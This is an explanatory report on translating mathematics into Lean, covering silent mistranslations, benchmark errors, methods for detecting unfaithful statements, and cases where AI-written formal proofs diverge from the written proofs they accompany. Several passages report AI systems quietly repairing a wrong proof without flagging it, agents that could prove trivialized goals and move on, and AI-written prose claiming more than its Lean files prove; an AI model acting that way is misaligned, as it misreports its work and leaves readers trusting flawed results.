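Letting a model revise its translations can correct some silent errors but introduce others. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on 186 textbook exercises and used Claude Opus 4.7 to compare its translations with reference versions. At the first attempt, 16 translations compiled but had the wrong meaning. When the model could revise its work using Lean's error messages, 14 of these became correct, but 8 new ones appeared, leaving 10.

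### Errors in reference translations

Researchers test translators and provers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with formal statements. People have often checked these statements, but they contain the same kinds of errors. miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, appeared in 2021, and people were still reporting new errors in it in April 2025, according to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025). Later that year, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reported discrepancies between the formal and ordinary versions of more than half of the problems. Some of the formal versions were simplified rather than false. After the researchers corrected both versions, the best accuracy of a system that translated each problem and then proved it rose from 40% to 70%. Errors in a benchmark can make a system look much weaker than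 it is.

Dai and colleagues found two wrong references in ProofNet#, the set of textbook exercises they used. One exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* is not an integer. The reference said, in effect:

```lean
theorem exercise_1_30 {n : ℕ} :
    ¬ ∃ a : ℤ, (∑ _i : Fin n, (1 : ℚ) / (n + 2)) = (a : ℚ) := by sorry
```

The terms of the sum are all the same, so it equals *n*/(*n* + 2). For *n* = 0 this is the integer 0, which makes the theorem false. For every other *n* it lies between 0 and 1, so the claim is trivial. The other reference was meant to state that a polynomial is a zero divisor, meaning that its product with some nonzero polynomial is 0. Instead, it stated that the polynomial divides 0, which is true of every polynomial.

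When a reference is wrong, a grader can mark down a faithful translation for differing from it. DeepSeek V4-Pro translated the exercise about fractions correctly, but Opus 4.7 counted the translation as a failure because it didn't match the reference.

Maestro proved in Lean that 22 statements in five benchmarks were false. Most of the errors were introduced in the formalization, though one was already in the source research paper. A search for false statements can't find those that are true but too easy, so the benchmarks may contain more errors.

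### Competition problems and advanced mathematics

Dai and colleagues found no sign that silent errors become more common as the mathematics gets harder, from competition problems to undergraduate textbooks. At the first attempt, 9.8% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's translations from miniF2F (competition problems) compiled with the wrong meaning, compared with 8.6% from ProofNet# (textbook exercises). More of the textbook translations failed to compile, but those failures are visible.

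The error rate may also depend on the area of mathematics. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, reviewers confirmed errors in 15 of 48 statements from real analysis (31%), 22 of 97 from algebra (23%), 14 of 63 from topology (22%) and 3 of 19 from complex analysis (16%). These groups are too small to rank the areas by error rate.

There is much less evidence for graduate mathematics. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark drawn from graduate-level texts, notes that earlier work on measuring faithfulness covered only competition and undergraduate problems and didn't check definitions. Advanced texts introduce many concepts that Mathlib lacks, so a translator has to write more definitions, and each one can be wrong or empty. Maestro's results are consistent with a higher error rate. It found six false statements among the 100 advanced algebra problems in FATE-X, but only two among the more than 650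 problems in PutnamBench. But different people built the two sets, so the difficulty of the mathematics may not be the reason.

*AI4SLT* (2026) describes a research-level project to build a Lean library for statistical learning theory. Three goals had incorrect formal statements that survived several rounds of AI review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, though the curve could rise above it. The AI agent kept leaving a `sorry` in the proof and proposing increasingly large changes to its structure, until a person found counterexamples to the statements. The failed proofs were a warning, but if the mistakes had instead made the goals easier, the agent could have proved them and moved on.

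## How can a wrong translation be caught?

Some tests for silent mistranslations examine only the formal statement. Others compare it with the original informal statement, or with a formal statement that experts already trust. Every method misses some errors, and most also reject some faithful translations.

### Looking for a counterexample

Before trying to prove a translated theorem, a system can try to prove its negation. For the version of `odd_square` that omits the assumption that *n* is odd, *n* = 2 is enough:

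```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℤ, n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h 2
  norm_num at h2
```

If Lean accepts a proof of the formal statement's negation, the statement is false. A related test is to try to prove `False` from the theorem's assumptions. If this succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the theorem is vacuously true.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks of this kind on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of its five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the program could certify the defect. Half of those 398 were axioms in a single benchmark, and 79 were counterexamples. Most of the other warnings concerned possible defects, such as a division with no proof that the divisor isn't 0. Several versions contain the same problems, so these figures don't give an error rate.

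A counterexample to the formal statement can mean either that the translation is wrong or that the original claim is false, since a faithful translation of a false claim is also false. Someone still has to check the translation against the original text.

The search also misses mistranslations that are true but too easy to prove. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) give a version of the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers in the wrong order. In this version, for every *y* in the set there is an *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), which is true because *x* can equal *y*. A short proof can expose such a mistake if the problem is supposed to be hard, but it would raise no suspicion for a textbook exercise. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of Erdős's Problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation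 until the system found a trivial proof.

### Comparing with a trusted statement

For some theorems, experts have already written and checked a formal statement. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) explains that such a reference helps so much because, once it and the translation are both in Lean, people can formally prove how they are related. The obvious test is to prove that each implies the other.

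Testing whether two statements imply each other accepts too many pairs, because any two proved theorems imply each other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Mathlib proves both, so a prover can assume either one, ignore it, and prove the other from the library. Stronger provers can do this for more pairs. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 104 pairs of statements that didn't mean the same thing. It proved both directions for 43 pairs under one prompt and 45 under another, both of which asked only for a proof that compiled.

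One remedy is to restrict the search for a proof, as the program BEq+ does by using a fixed list of proof strategies. According to *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), BEq+ recognized 48.3% of the correct translations in a test set called ProofNetVerif, compared with 30.9% for a simpler program.

Li and colleagues instead accept a finished proof only if it turns one statement into the other through a chain of permitted steps. A step may rearrange the logic, replace an expression with one that Mathlib proves equivalent, change a variable, or weaken the statement, for example by dropping one half of an "and". A library theorem can justify a replacement but can't prove the conclusion by itself.

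Li and colleagues tested their search program on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif. It accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and none of the others, while BEq+ accepted 61.8% of the equivalent pairs and ten that weren't equivalent. However, Li and colleagues had first changed 102 labels from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", and they reviewed most of these because their programs hadn't accepted the pairs. With the original labels, the new program accepted 51.4% of the equivalent pairs and BEq+ accepted 48.8%. The difference in false acceptances is more convincing. On 100 pairs that weren't equivalent, half of them built to test such programs, BEq+ accepted 54 and the new program accepted none.

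More computing time barely helped the search. But when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs and a separate program checked them for forbidden steps, the share of equivalent pairs accepted rose from 65.4% to 81.1%, on a slightly different set of pairs. The program still accepted none of the 104 wrong pairs.

A rejection here means only that the system found no acceptable proof. An acceptance is reliable only if the reference is correct, since a translation that repeats the reference's mistake will pass. Most new theorems have no trusted formal statement to use as a reference.

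### Translating back into ordinary language

Someone who can't read Lean can ask a model to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. If `odd_square` is missing the assumption that the integer is odd, the translation should be "the square of every integer leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8", and a reader may notice that "odd" is missing. But the model may instead produce the familiar theorem, with "odd" included.

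*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) added a formal comparison. A model formalizes a text, translates the result back into ordinary language, and formalizes that translation. A solver, a program that can decide whether logical formulas are equivalent, then compares the two formal versions. The researchers tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. They did not test it on mathematics or in Lean.

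Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. When a rule failed, a model tried to find and repair the faulty step, which raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%. A separate language model then compared each original rule with its back-translation. It found changes of meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often in rules that had failed as in rules that had passed. It also reported changes in about 16% of the rules that passed, though its judgments were noisy. In a small human check, 13 of 14 formalizations that had passed were faithful, but so were 8 of 11 that had failed.

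These results make sense because the solver compares the first formal version with another version derived from it, rather than with the original text. If the first translation drops "odd" and the later ones are accurate, both formal versions lack the word and the test passes, but if the first translation is right and a later one is wrong, the test fails. Failure therefore mainly suggests that a text is hard to translate, which can help people decide what to read first.

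### A critic that reads both versions

A critic can compare the original statement directly with its Lean translation. The two-model criterion that Zhang and colleagues used matched the majority judgment of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by Aristotle. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that passed the criterion. Of the seven that compiled but failed it, they considered only four wrong.

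A critic's rejections become less informative as translators improve. If a critic misjudges 10% of faithful translations and 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% of the translations are wrong. This may explain why most of GPT-5.2's rejections of translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were mistaken. GPT-5.2 was also inconsistent, and once gave grades of 10 and 2 to essentially identical translations by the two models.

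*MathAtlas* tested how well automatic judges recognize faithful translations of graduate-level mathematics. Its test contains 200 translated definitions and statements that compile, chosen to balance faithful and unfaithful ones. CriticLean is a family of models trained specifically to judge whether translations are faithful.

| Judge | Graduate definitions | Graduate statements | Two easier test sets |
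|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 80% | 82% and 79% |
| CriticLean, larger model | 80% | 75% | 83% and 86% |
| CriticLean, smaller model | 68% | 56% | 82% and 84% |

The smaller CriticLean model did little better than guessing on graduate statements, though it scored respectably on the easier sets. GPT-5.2 had an advantage because its prompt included examples from MathAtlas. Newer critics may do better, but a high score on undergraduate problems is poor evidence of how well a critic will do on harder ones.

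The benchmark's own results depend on such a judge. GPT-5.2 was too expensive to use for all the grading, so the larger CriticLean model did it. It judged that the best translators in the study got 9.8% of statements and 16.7% of definitions right. Because it misjudges about a quarter of the test statements, it can't measure such low rates precisely.

An overall verdict also doesn't show where a mistake is. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* had models check for one type of error at a time, such as a missing condition or the wrong kind of number. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. It did best on missing conditions and wrong definitions. Experts can use these reports to decide where to look, but they have to dismiss about three false reports for every correct one.

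*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) makes the comparison passage by passage instead. It links each passage to the Lean code that expresses it, which may be in several places, and labels each link for faithfulness. It also tests whether a critic notices when the supplied text leaves a passage ambiguous, in which case the critic should abstain.

### Testing known consequences

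A faithful translation should have the consequences that the original has. For example, `odd_square` should imply that (−3)² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8:

```lean
example (candidate : ∀ n : ℤ, Odd n → n ^ 2 % 8 = 1) : (-3 : ℤ) ^ 2 % 8 = 1 :=
  candidate (-3) ⟨-2, by norm_num⟩
```

The mistranslation about natural numbers fails this test because it doesn't apply to −3. But the proof must use the candidate translation, because Lean can also calculate (−3)² directly, and a prover that did so would pass any candidate.

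A complete test must show both that the candidate implies the known consequences and that those consequences together imply the candidate. The false version without "odd" would pass the first check alone, because it implies everything the correct theorem does.

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides such tests for 178 graduate and research-level problems. Experts checked a reference statement for each problem. A language model then proposed consequences of that statement, called shadows, and Lean confirmed that together they were equivalent to it. For example, if a theorem concludes "B and C", one shadow can conclude B and another C. Writing the tests for a problem took about ten minutes on average, and researchers can reuse them for any number of translations.

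The verdicts matched those of experts on 98.8% of translations, compared with 80.6% for BEq+. Compilation alone agreed with the experts on only 17.8%, so most of the translations were apparently wrong, and even a test that rejected everything might have scored about 80%. The best system in the study, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and extra Lean tools, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% passed. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its reference statement.

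Mohammad and Sheikh's method needs no reference translation. A program makes a specific change to the original, such as dropping an assumption, and a language model looks for statements that follow from one version but not the other. Another model translates these statements into Lean, and a prover spends up to 30 seconds testing each one against the candidate. In one example, the original theorem was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The candidate omitted "closed", and the function 1/*x* between 0 and 1 exposed the error.

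One study compared several methods on statements that a program had altered. Each method's threshold was set to reject about 3% of faithful translations, or 2% for compilation.

| Method | Wrong translations detected |
|---|---|
| Check whether the statement compiles | 11.4% |
| Check whether a prover can prove it | 41.2% |
| Translate it back and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask a language model to judge it | 63.3% |
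| Test its consequences | 89.6% |

The paper's pilot study found that 19% of a leading system's translations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. In a separate experiment, using the consequence tests to choose among four candidates and suggest repairs reduced the share of wrong translations from 19.4% to 10.3%.

These figures should be treated with some caution. Mohammad and Sheikh say their benchmark has 2,183 pairs, but the categories they list add up to 2,132, and their abstract gives the 41.2% as the result for compilation. Their definition of faithfulness also has the weakness that Li and colleagues identified. It counts two statements as equivalent if each can be proved from the other using the library, so the trivial version of the extreme value theorem passes as equivalent to the real one. A perfect prover would accept the trivial version, so the method can detect such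 errors only because its prover is limited.

In another of the paper's examples, the translation turned a true theorem into a false statement, which is more serious than the difference of convention the paper describes. The theorem says that if a homomorphism between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. The statement is false for monoids because adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. The consequence test accepted the translation, but a separate comparison of the types flagged the change.

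### Expert reading

An expert can read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This is much easier when the statement is short and uses only existing definitions. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) wrote a five-line statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, by hand, using only definitions from Mathlib. They gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow, and it produced about 5,000 lines of Lean. Because the statement used only existing definitions, the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial by inventing a convenient definition.

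One of the authors then spent a week reviewing the code and judged that only one of the agent's 62 new definitions was well designed. Most of the others were too specific to reuse. The theorem's statement didn't use these definitions, so their flaws didn't cast doubt on the theorem. If it had used them, a reader would have needed to check their meaning as well.

Experts don't always agree on what a faithful statement must contain. Any two reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the 59 translations in the sample that Zhang and colleagues studied. One dispute was about a map that preserves multiplication. This property was explicit in the original but not in the Lean statement, where the map's type already guaranteed it. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. Another proof wouldn't settle that disagreement, because the reviewers differed over whether a property guaranteed by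 the type counts as stated.

### The judgment that remains

Each method relies on someone's reading of ordinary language. A critic or an expert compares the formal statement with the original, and a back-translation helps only if someone compares it with the original too. Consequence tests rely on a judgment about what follows from the original. A search for counterexamples can show that a formal statement is false, but not that a true one has the intended meaning. Lean can check the translation against a trusted reference, but people trust the reference because someone has read it.

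Better software can't remove the need for a natural-language critique of the translation. A formal proof that two claims agree needs both claims in a formal language, and the original is in English. Anyone who uses Lean to check a theorem from a paper is therefore also relying on a natural-language critique.

A critic who checks only the translated statement has much less to read than one who checks the proof, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. In Ilin and Nugent's project, five lines had to be compared with the original and about 5,000 did not. In the files that OpenAI published in August, the proofs were about 370 times as long as the statements. These ratios overstate the difference somewhat, because the original textbook proof would be much shorter than the Lean code. But a critic of that proof would have to judge every inference, while a reader of the formal statement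 can ignore the proof. Several people can also check the same few lines.

Checking only the formal statement, and not the proof, saves the most work for a theorem such as Fermat's Last Theorem, where 13 million lines of Lean support a one-line claim about whole numbers. It saves much less when the statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions, because a reader has to compare those with the original too. Even a short statement can be hard to judge, as the dispute over one of OpenAI's ten formalizations shows.

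## If Lean accepts the theorem, is the written proof correct?

The written proof may still be wrong, because Lean checks only the formal proof. If Lean accepts the formal proof and the formal statement is a faithful translation of the original theorem, then the theorem is true. But an AI system can start from a flawed written proof and produce a valid formal proof of the same theorem without correcting the written one.

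### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The written proof gives the roots of *p* as −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once. It concludes that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and that this is at least 0 because both factors are nonnegative for *x* ≥ −1.

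The theorem is true, but both steps of the proof are wrong. The double root is 1, so the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the written factorization gives −1. The second step would fail even if the first were right, because the factor *x* − 1 is negative at *x* = 0.

The researchers gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model worked out the correct roots and returned a valid proof, along these lines:

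```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

If the `have` line contained the written factorization instead, `ring` would fail, exposing the mistake. The mistake was silently corrected in the formal proof. The formal statement is faithful to the written one, so comparing the two statements can't reveal the problem.

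A translator can also replace a correct written proof with a different correct proof, and Lean then checks only the replacement. Bastounis and colleagues' second theorem says that the trace of *A*² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when the matrix *A* is symmetric, meaning that its entry in row *i* and column *j* equals its entry in row *j* and column *i*. The written proof changes coordinates so that all entries off the diagonal become 0, which makes the trace a sum of squares. The model's Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates, because symmetry already makes the trace equal to the sum of the squares of all the entries of *A*. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *c*), this sum is *a*² + 2*b*² + *c*².

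Such replacements are to be expected when a repair loop stops as soon as Lean accepts the proof. If the written proof contains an invalid step, a model that follows it exactly will never finish, so it can succeed only by departing from the text. Jiang and colleagues' system did this with 21 wrong proofs in 2022.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper with a proof that this can happen when an external force acts on the fluid. It also published Lean code, which it described as a formalization of the paper's results.

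Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code and found two places where they differ. The first is an estimate for an operator *N*, which gives the rate at which a function changes in one fixed direction. The functions are defined on a torus, a square with opposite edges glued together. The proof has to undo *N* by finding a function whose rate of change in that direction is a given function *F*. To bound the first *m* derivatives of the function it finds, the paper uses the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the Lean code uses the first *m* + 5.

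Both proofs write *F* as a sum of waves with different frequencies *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency *k* has size at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4). Undoing *N* raises the exponent by 1 and taking *m* derivatives raises it by *m*, which leaves (1 + |*k*|)^−3. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite because any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof instead applies a more general lemma that leads to (1 + |*k*|)^−4, so it needs *F* to have one more bounded derivative.

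The Lean estimate is weaker than the paper's because it assumes more about *F*, but it is strong enough for the Lean proof of the main theorem. The paper's estimate also appears to be right, since the count of powers works out. The corresponding Lean theorem doesn't establish that estimate, so the reason to believe it is the paper's argument.

The second difference is in a proof that the equations OpenAI constructed have only one solution. The proof takes two solutions and shows that the difference between their velocities is zero. One step bounds an integral involving the difference between their pressures, over a region whose size depends on a number *R*. In the table, *B* measures the size of the velocity difference in that region, *A* measures how steeply that difference varies, and *C* is a constant.

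| | Paper | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | (*C*/*R*) · [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4)*B*^(3/4)] | *C* · [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4)*B*^(3/4)] |
| When it holds | Almost every time | Every time |
| Main tools | A published bound on Riesz transforms, which relate pressure to velocity | A Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function by its derivatives, and a simpler bound on Riesz transforms |

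The paper bounds *B* in terms of *A*, but that inequality can't be used to remove *A* from the Lean bound. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it covers every time instead of almost every time. Here the formal proof uses a substantially different argument, so Lean's acceptance of it isn't evidence for the paper's argument.

Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They found two steps that Lean hadn't checked in the form the paper gives, but they didn't show that either step is wrong. They also expect to find mismatches in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they have examined it only briefly.

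Comparing the proofs by hand took a long time. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes, so a critic may be useful for this work. But the model had been told which step to check and that its translation might be unfaithful. A fairer test would also include steps with faithful translations, to see how often the model reports a mismatch that isn't there.

### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

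Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem, though the theorem they prove is narrower than this claim. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs.

Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and observes that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *r* exists only if *n* does. If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, there is always a solution, namely *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so no such *n* exists. Lean nevertheless accepts this translation, simplified from the one in the paper:

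```lean
def B (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n
noncomputable def least : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | B n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (least + 1)
theorem expand : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The function `sInf` returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A similar convention makes 1/0 equal to 0 in Lean. Lean's `r` is therefore 1, although the textbook's *r* doesn't exist.

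Bastounis and colleagues require a trustworthy translator to refuse such a text, so the translator has to decide whether *n* exists. They prove that no program can decide whether the required *n* exists for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients in *n* and at least nine other unknowns, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

The proof turns questions about programs into questions about equations. An earlier result provides, for any program, an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. The number *n* in the textbook definition then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Logicians already knew that deciding whether such an input exists is harder than the halting problem. The researchers then add more alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition to get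 a series of problems whose difficulty has no finite limit, which is where the slogan comes from.

The theorem requires the translator to always give an answer and to refuse any text that refers to something that doesn't exist. Without the first requirement, a translator could abstain when it couldn't determine whether a faithful translation was possible. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI translator will have to do this in many cases.

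The second requirement is also open to question. A translator could state the textbook's hidden assumption as a separate theorem:

```lean
theorem least_exists : ∃ n : ℕ, B n := by sorry
```

One can write this line without knowing whether it is true, because a faithful translation of a false claim is a false formal statement. Here the claim is false, so nobody can replace the `sorry` with a proof. For other equations, finding out whether the claim is true may be extremely hard, but that difficulty comes from the mathematics, and a human reader of the textbook would face it too.

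We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how often translators will fail on real papers, whose authors usually have reason to think the objects they define exist.

In spring 2026, Meta researchers announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. They had used AI systems to check the translations for faithfulness. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones in autoformalization, but Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results and disagreed. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were formalized, and he couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another reported that the system had proved only those parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. These comments are about individual books, so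 they don't give an error rate for all 26, but they show that AI review can miss widespread errors.

### Who needs the written proof to be right?

For many purposes, it is enough to know that the theorem is true. A programmer who relies on a theorem about an algorithm's speed doesn't need to know its proof. A mathematician can cite a paper's main theorem without using anything from its proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean establishes the theorem in these cases, provided the Lean statement faithfully expresses the written one.

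A mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result needs more than Lean's acceptance of the theorem. Someone who cites OpenAI's estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives can't rely on the Lean code, which proves it only with *m* + 5. Anyone who wants to adapt the method to another problem also needs its steps to be valid. In the cubic example, a reader who trusted the wrong factorization would conclude that *p* changes sign at 1, but *p* touches zero there and stays positive on both sides.

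AI developers may also need written proofs to be correct. Bastounis and colleagues point out that future models will learn from the mathematical literature, so wrong proofs that people accept because of a Lean file could become training data. A Lean proof by a different route also doesn't show whether a model reasons well in ordinary language. A developer who wants to know that would learn more by checking the individual steps of the written argument.

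Many mathematicians also read proofs to understand why a theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that accepting a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results, but he wouldn't say he knows they are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself.

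Some mathematicians have started to repair the written proofs. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. A model could also translate the Lean proof back into English to replace the original text. That could produce a correct written proof even if the original was wrong, but someone would still have to check that the new text matches the Lean proof.

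### Lean code that proves something else

Lean code that accompanies a paper doesn't always prove even the main theorem. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports on his blog, Xena, that about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of these cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this corollary an impressive achievement in itself but not the main result. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved the whole conjecture. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published the release before some of the formalizations were complete.

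None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three were withdrawn because of the same sign error. Around 55% of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so a single error in a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code.

A complete Lean proof gives us better reason to trust a theorem, but it might not have exposed the sign error. If the theorem was false, a faithful formal statement of it would have had no valid proof, so the attempt to formalize it would have failed. If the theorem was true, the model might have proved it another way and left the error in the paper.

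### Four questions to ask

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who reads that a theorem "is checked in Lean". He considers them particularly important for AI-generated code.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? | Read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on |
| Does the code compile? | Run it, in a sandbox if the author is an AI system |
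| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Check for `sorry`, extra axioms and altered definitions |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Recheck the proof with other kernels |

Software can mostly answer the last three questions. The first can be easy for a Lean expert, but Buzzard gives an example where it isn't. Axiom Math's file stating the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully.

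He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a faulty definition removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. This argument doesn't rule out a definition that wrongly adds groups to the list, because that would make the theorem easier to prove, or even trivial if the definition were broad enough.

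A formal proof can pass the mechanical tests and still be described wrongly in prose. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind a small website written by AI models. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

None of the four questions is about the written proof. For the cubic theorem, the statement matches, the code compiles, it proves what it states, and it doesn't rely on a kernel bug, but the written proof is still wrong. To find that out, a reader has to check whether the formal proof follows the written one, or check the written proof directly.

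### Was it the problem people meant?

The Navier–Stokes proof also led to a dispute about the original problem. The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official description in 2000 for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize. It gives several options, and option C allows an external force. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's result unambiguously solves option C.

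But most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. OpenAI's proof uses a force chosen very precisely to cause the blow-up, unlike anything that could occur in the real world. Later in September, three mathematicians proved that the method can't be extended to the case without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem for the equations is not.

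Others consider the version with a force reasonable. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that OpenAI's proof completed, points out that all known fluids are under some external force. But he was defending the presence of a force in general, and a natural force such as gravity is very different from one designed to make the equations fail.

A Lean statement can match option C exactly, with no mistranslation, and a mathematician can still say that option C was never the interesting question. Comparing the formal statement with the official description can't resolve this disagreement, because the official description permits the force. Someone who reads that "Navier–Stokes" has been checked in Lean needs to know which version of the problem the theorem covers.

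## Which mathematics is still impractical to formalize?

Formalizing a proof in Lean used to take too many resources for nearly all research mathematics, but in 2026 AI systems formalized some of the longest proofs ever written. Within mathematics, the main obstacles now are concepts that Mathlib lacks, the size of the code, and papers that omit many details. These obstacles all look temporary. Applied reasoning has a permanent one, because it also relies on claims about the world, which no formal proof can establish.

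### From working weeks to days

In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that a person needed about one working week to formalize a page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, applies their estimate to OpenAI's 166-page paper on fluid flow. He assumes that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, which gives 132,800 hours of human labour, while OpenAI took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours don't reflect how many computers ran at once, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

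The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Formalizing its proof was one of the largest such projects and took people about 20 work-years, according to Hales.

| Project | Who wrote the formal proof | Lines of code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | 500,000 | 20 work-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic's Claude agents | 13 million | 11 days |
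| Classification of finite simple groups | Axiom Math's agents | 43.1 million | 24 days |

The line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI systems write long-winded code. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

Anthropic's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed. According to its report, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others, so that dozens of agents could work on different theorems at once. Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which Anthropic says caught several false statements early. On the fifth morning, the agents planned to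 spend another one to three weeks on a result by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. The run produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes.

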